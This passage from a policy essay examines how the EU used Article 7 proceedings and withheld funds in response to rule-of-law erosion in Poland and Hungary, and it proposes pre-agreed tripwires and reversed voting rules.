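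Personnel records and tallies are only as reliable as whoever keeps them. In the invented republic, the adviser runs the payroll and holds the voter register. By the end of year four, an observer investigating the adviser would have to ask the adviser for the evidence. Observers therefore need to start copying such records before they have any reason for suspicion.

Records also can't replace judgement, because someone still has to decide whether an enlarged court has been captured. Coders in other countries could record a first assessment from the legal texts alone, before reading any commentary. If they later changed their minds, the observatory could ask which new fact had persuaded them.

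### Warnings without consequences

The European Union had ample warning about Poland and Hungary. Its strongest political tool is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which allows it to suspend a member state's voting rights. The first stage only establishes a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values, such as the rule of law, and needs the consent of the European Parliament and four fifths of the governments in the Council. Before the EU can impose sanctions, every government except the accused must also agree that the breach is serious and persistent.

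The European Commission noticed the problem in Poland almost at once and opened a formal dialogue on 13 January 2016, 49 days after parliament voided the election of five constitutional judges. That July it found a systemic threat to the rule of law and gave the government three months to respond. The government disagreed on every point. After more than 25 letters and two further recommendations, the Commission triggered Article 7 on 20 December 2017. President Duda signed two of the disputed judicial laws the same day, according to European Sources Online's *Rule of Law*. Even then, the Commission insisted that triggering Article 7 was "not a nuclear option" and gave Poland three more months to comply.

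Hungary's case took far longer to begin. The European Parliament triggered Article 7 in September 2018, more than five years after judges chosen by Fidesz had gained a majority on the Constitutional Court. The Council then held nine hearings. By November 2025, the EU's justice commissioner had reported "no progress" on most of the Commission's concerns, according to XpatLoop's *EC Still Shares Concerns that Triggered Article 7 Procedure Against Hungary* (2025). The European Parliament (2025) found that the decline had worsened considerably since the procedure began.

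Like the earlier timelines, the table counts from the first signals, which were Hungary's July 2010 change to its rule for nominating judges and the Polish parliament's vote of 25 November 2015.

| Event | Date | Months after first signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Poland** | | |
| Commission opens dialogue | January 2016 | 2 |
| First formal recommendation | July 2016 | 8 |
| Government's choice takes over the tribunal | December 2016 | 13 |
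| Commission triggers Article 7 | December 2017 | 25 |
| **Hungary** | | |
| Fidesz's judges gain a majority | Spring 2013 | 33 |
| Parliament triggers Article 7 | September 2018 | 98 |
| Council suspends funds | December 2022 | 149 |
| Voters remove the government | April 2026 | 189 |

Neither case reached the sanctions stage. While both governments were under the procedure, each could block sanctions against the other. In May 2025 a diplomat told Euronews (2025) that there were probably still not enough votes to go further. When a government uses legal methods, it is also harder for others to agree that there is anything to punish. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that defenders of democracy often disagree about whether a threat exists.

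Courts could act without unanimity among member states, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2018 over the retirement of Polish judges. In April 2026 the court found for the first time that a national law, Hungary's 2021 restriction on portraying homosexuality to minors, directly breached the EU's basic values (Wahl 2026, *Hungary: Rule-of-Law Developments*). The ruling came nine days after Orbán lost the election. It may still help in future cases, though it covers only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches.

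### Withholding money

Since January 2021, the EU has also been able to suspend budget payments without a unanimous vote if breaches of the rule of law put its money at risk. On 15 December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary, mainly over corruption and public procurement. The EU withheld billions more under separate conditions attached to its programmes.

The EU's pressure on Hungary was inconsistent. In December 2023 the Commission judged that Hungary had reformed its courts enough to unblock €10.2 billion. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that a summit was due to start the next day and that Hungary had tied its decisions on Ukraine to its EU money. The timing gave other governments reason to think that a veto could win concessions, though it doesn't prove a bargain. XpatLoop reported that in November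 2025 about €18 billion was still blocked and that Hungary had permanently lost €1 billion of it.

Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, believes the suspension of EU money worked. She told the Parliament in November 2026 that Orbán's system could not have grown without that money and had collapsed soon after it stopped. The timing fits her claim, and the lost money may have added to the stagnation that hurt Fidesz. But the election came more than three years after the suspension, and inflation would have angered voters anyway. Law and Justice also lost power while the EU was withholding money from Poland, but two defeats are too few to isolate the effect of withholding money.

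Lifting the measures was much quicker. Magyar's government reported on 9 September 2026 that it had met the conditions, and the Council ended the suspension on 13 October, according to Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026). At that point, €4.2 billion of the original sum was still recoverable. The Article 7 procedure remained open. The European Parliament expected to vote in December on closing it, which requires a two-thirds majority, and the parties disagreed about whether Hungary had done enough.

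Poland shows the danger of easing pressure too soon. In 2024 the Commission released €137 billion and closed the Article 7 procedure, largely on the basis of a plan from Donald Tusk's new government. Maurice points out that Poland still had not fully carried out the plan in 2026. The judicial council that the EU's court considers unlawfully established was still overseeing appointments, and 60% of the Supreme Court's judges had been appointed through its procedures. The EU had given up its leverage, though much of the obstruction came from a president and a tribunal that Tusk did not control.

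### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Most of the delay in Poland came after the European Commission had detected the problem. A tripwire, meaning a penalty agreed in advance, could have shortened that delay. Suppose the EU had agreed in 2014 to stop some payments whenever a government left a constitutional court's ruling unpublished for 30 days. Poland's government refused to publish the ruling of 9 March 2016, so the payments would have stopped on 8 April, eight months before the government's candidate took over the tribunal. Nobody can know whether the government would have backed down, but the pressure would have come while most of the tribunal's judges were still independent.

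The governments could also reverse the vote, so that a suspension takes effect unless a majority blocks it. Under Article 7, a government that wants to avoid a quarrel can protect the accused country by doing nothing, but with a reversed vote it would have to defend that country openly. Governments would have to accept this rule before they knew which of them it would affect, and it would be hard to introduce once one of them was already in decline.

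Automatic responses can also do harm. A rule that stopped payments whenever a parliament ended constitutional judges' terms early would have penalised Hungary's new government in 2026 for an amendment that also restored the court's lost powers. Opponents could set off an alarm deliberately, for example if a hostile court issued an order that no government could carry out within seven days. Penalties can also hurt the wrong people. The 2022 measures excluded many Hungarian universities from the EU's student exchange and research programmes because the foundations running those universities were covered by the decision.

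But discretion can also be abused. In *Brussels' Double Standards Exposed as It Prepares To Drop Hungary Case*, published in a conservative magazine, Kottász argues that Article 7 cannot be an impartial safeguard if the EU switches it on and off according to who wins elections. Maurice, who wants more enforcement, reports a similar criticism. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen belongs to the same European party as Tusk, and she signalled before the Polish election that she intended to release the money.

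A sensible compromise would automate only a small first step. A missed deadline might trigger a 60-day freeze on 5% of payments, with students and researchers exempt and a public hearing required within that time. A larger suspension would still need a decision by people who had heard the government's side. To end a suspension, Maurice proposes releasing money in stages as the government completes each reform, and continuing to monitor afterwards.

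The people who certify that a breach has happened should not gain from the outcome, and the accused government should be able to appeal to a court. If software made the finding on its own, whoever controlled it could cut off an honest government's money by reporting a breach that never happened.
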